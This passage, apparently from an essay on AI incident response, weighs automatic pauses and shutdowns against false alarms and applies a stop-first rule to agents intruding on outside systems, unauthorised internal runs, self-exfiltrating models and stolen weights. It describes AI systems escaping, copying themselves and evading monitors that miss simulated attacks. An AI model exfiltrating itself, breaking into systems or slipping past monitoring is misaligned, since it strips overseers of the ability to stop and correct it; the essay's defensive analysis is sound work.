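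Perez's evidence suggests that the ability to stop these systems is often missing. Among 1,213 incidents of AI harm recorded up to May 2026, about 80% had no stop at all. Where a stop was feasible but absent, incidents involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, whereas those involving fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring mostly lacked anyone with clear legal authority. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because the two language models that did the first round of coding agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Another limitation is that few of the incidents were escapes.

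### False alarms

The main objection to stopping automatically is that most alarms may be false. Each false alarm interrupts real work, and staff who see too many may start to ignore them. The monitoring also costs money even when nothing happens. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's safety monitoring increases the computing power it uses during development by 20%.

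A pause can be reversed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to an internal model built for long tasks after it behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. The company then added monitoring and restored limited access.

The case for pausing a single run is very strong. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause wastes $1,000 of work and a real escape would cost $10 million. Pausing then makes sense if the alarm has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, a standard that even a very poor detector could meet. A wrongful car chase, by contrast, can kill someone.

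This reply is weaker for larger stops. Anthropic's customers regained access to Fable, but only after losing weeks of use. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the July incident, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold, at what it called significant cost. Abruptly stopping an agent that is running machinery can also be dangerous. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where shutting down in the wrong order can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent. Agents in such jobs need a backup ready to take over before anyone pauses them.

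At the top of the scale, a false alarm could cut off power to hospitals. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable at that level and asks for very strong evidence before anyone acts, while conceding that it may not arrive quickly. This is another reason to use small pauses generously, since they make it less likely that anyone will face that decision.

Detectors also miss attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials, and caught only eight in all ten. An automatic pause does nothing if the detector misses the attack, so companies still need records that let them trace an agent afterwards.

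### Applying the rule to the five cases

An agent that breaks into outside systems should be stopped first and traced afterwards. The victim can block it without knowing who operates it, and an operator that recognises its own agent loses little by pausing it. Both should save their logs before cleaning up.

An unauthorised run inside a company comes closest to justifying a wait, because the company can use its own records to find the machines involved. But the company should immediately block the run's access to the internet, the model's weights and more computing power. Once it has done so, spending a few hours tracing the run may be reasonable. If it can't block that access, it should shut down more machines than it thinks it needs to.

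Self-exfiltration is the clearest case for stopping an AI system immediately, because every copy can make more. Responders should isolate the first outside machine as soon as they find it, even if they don't yet know how the model got there. If the copies have already spread widely, stopping them all immediately may be impossible or may do terrible damage. Responders then have to contain what they can while they search for the rest, which puts them in a much worse position than police who choose to let a car go.

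Stolen weights also require a fast response, but the growth formula fits them less well because a file on a thief's disk doesn't double by itself. The developer should immediately close the route the thief used and ask hosting companies to freeze any accounts involved. If police are watching a thief who hasn't yet shared the file, they might reasonably wait a short time to identify a buyer or a second hiding place. The thief could upload the file in the meantime, however, and that risk is too great if the model could help kill large numbers of people.

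Responders need to stop a system built on published weights only when somebody uses it to do harm. If an agent built on those weights spreads through other people's computers, responders should treat it like self-exfiltration and start with whichever infected machines they can reach.
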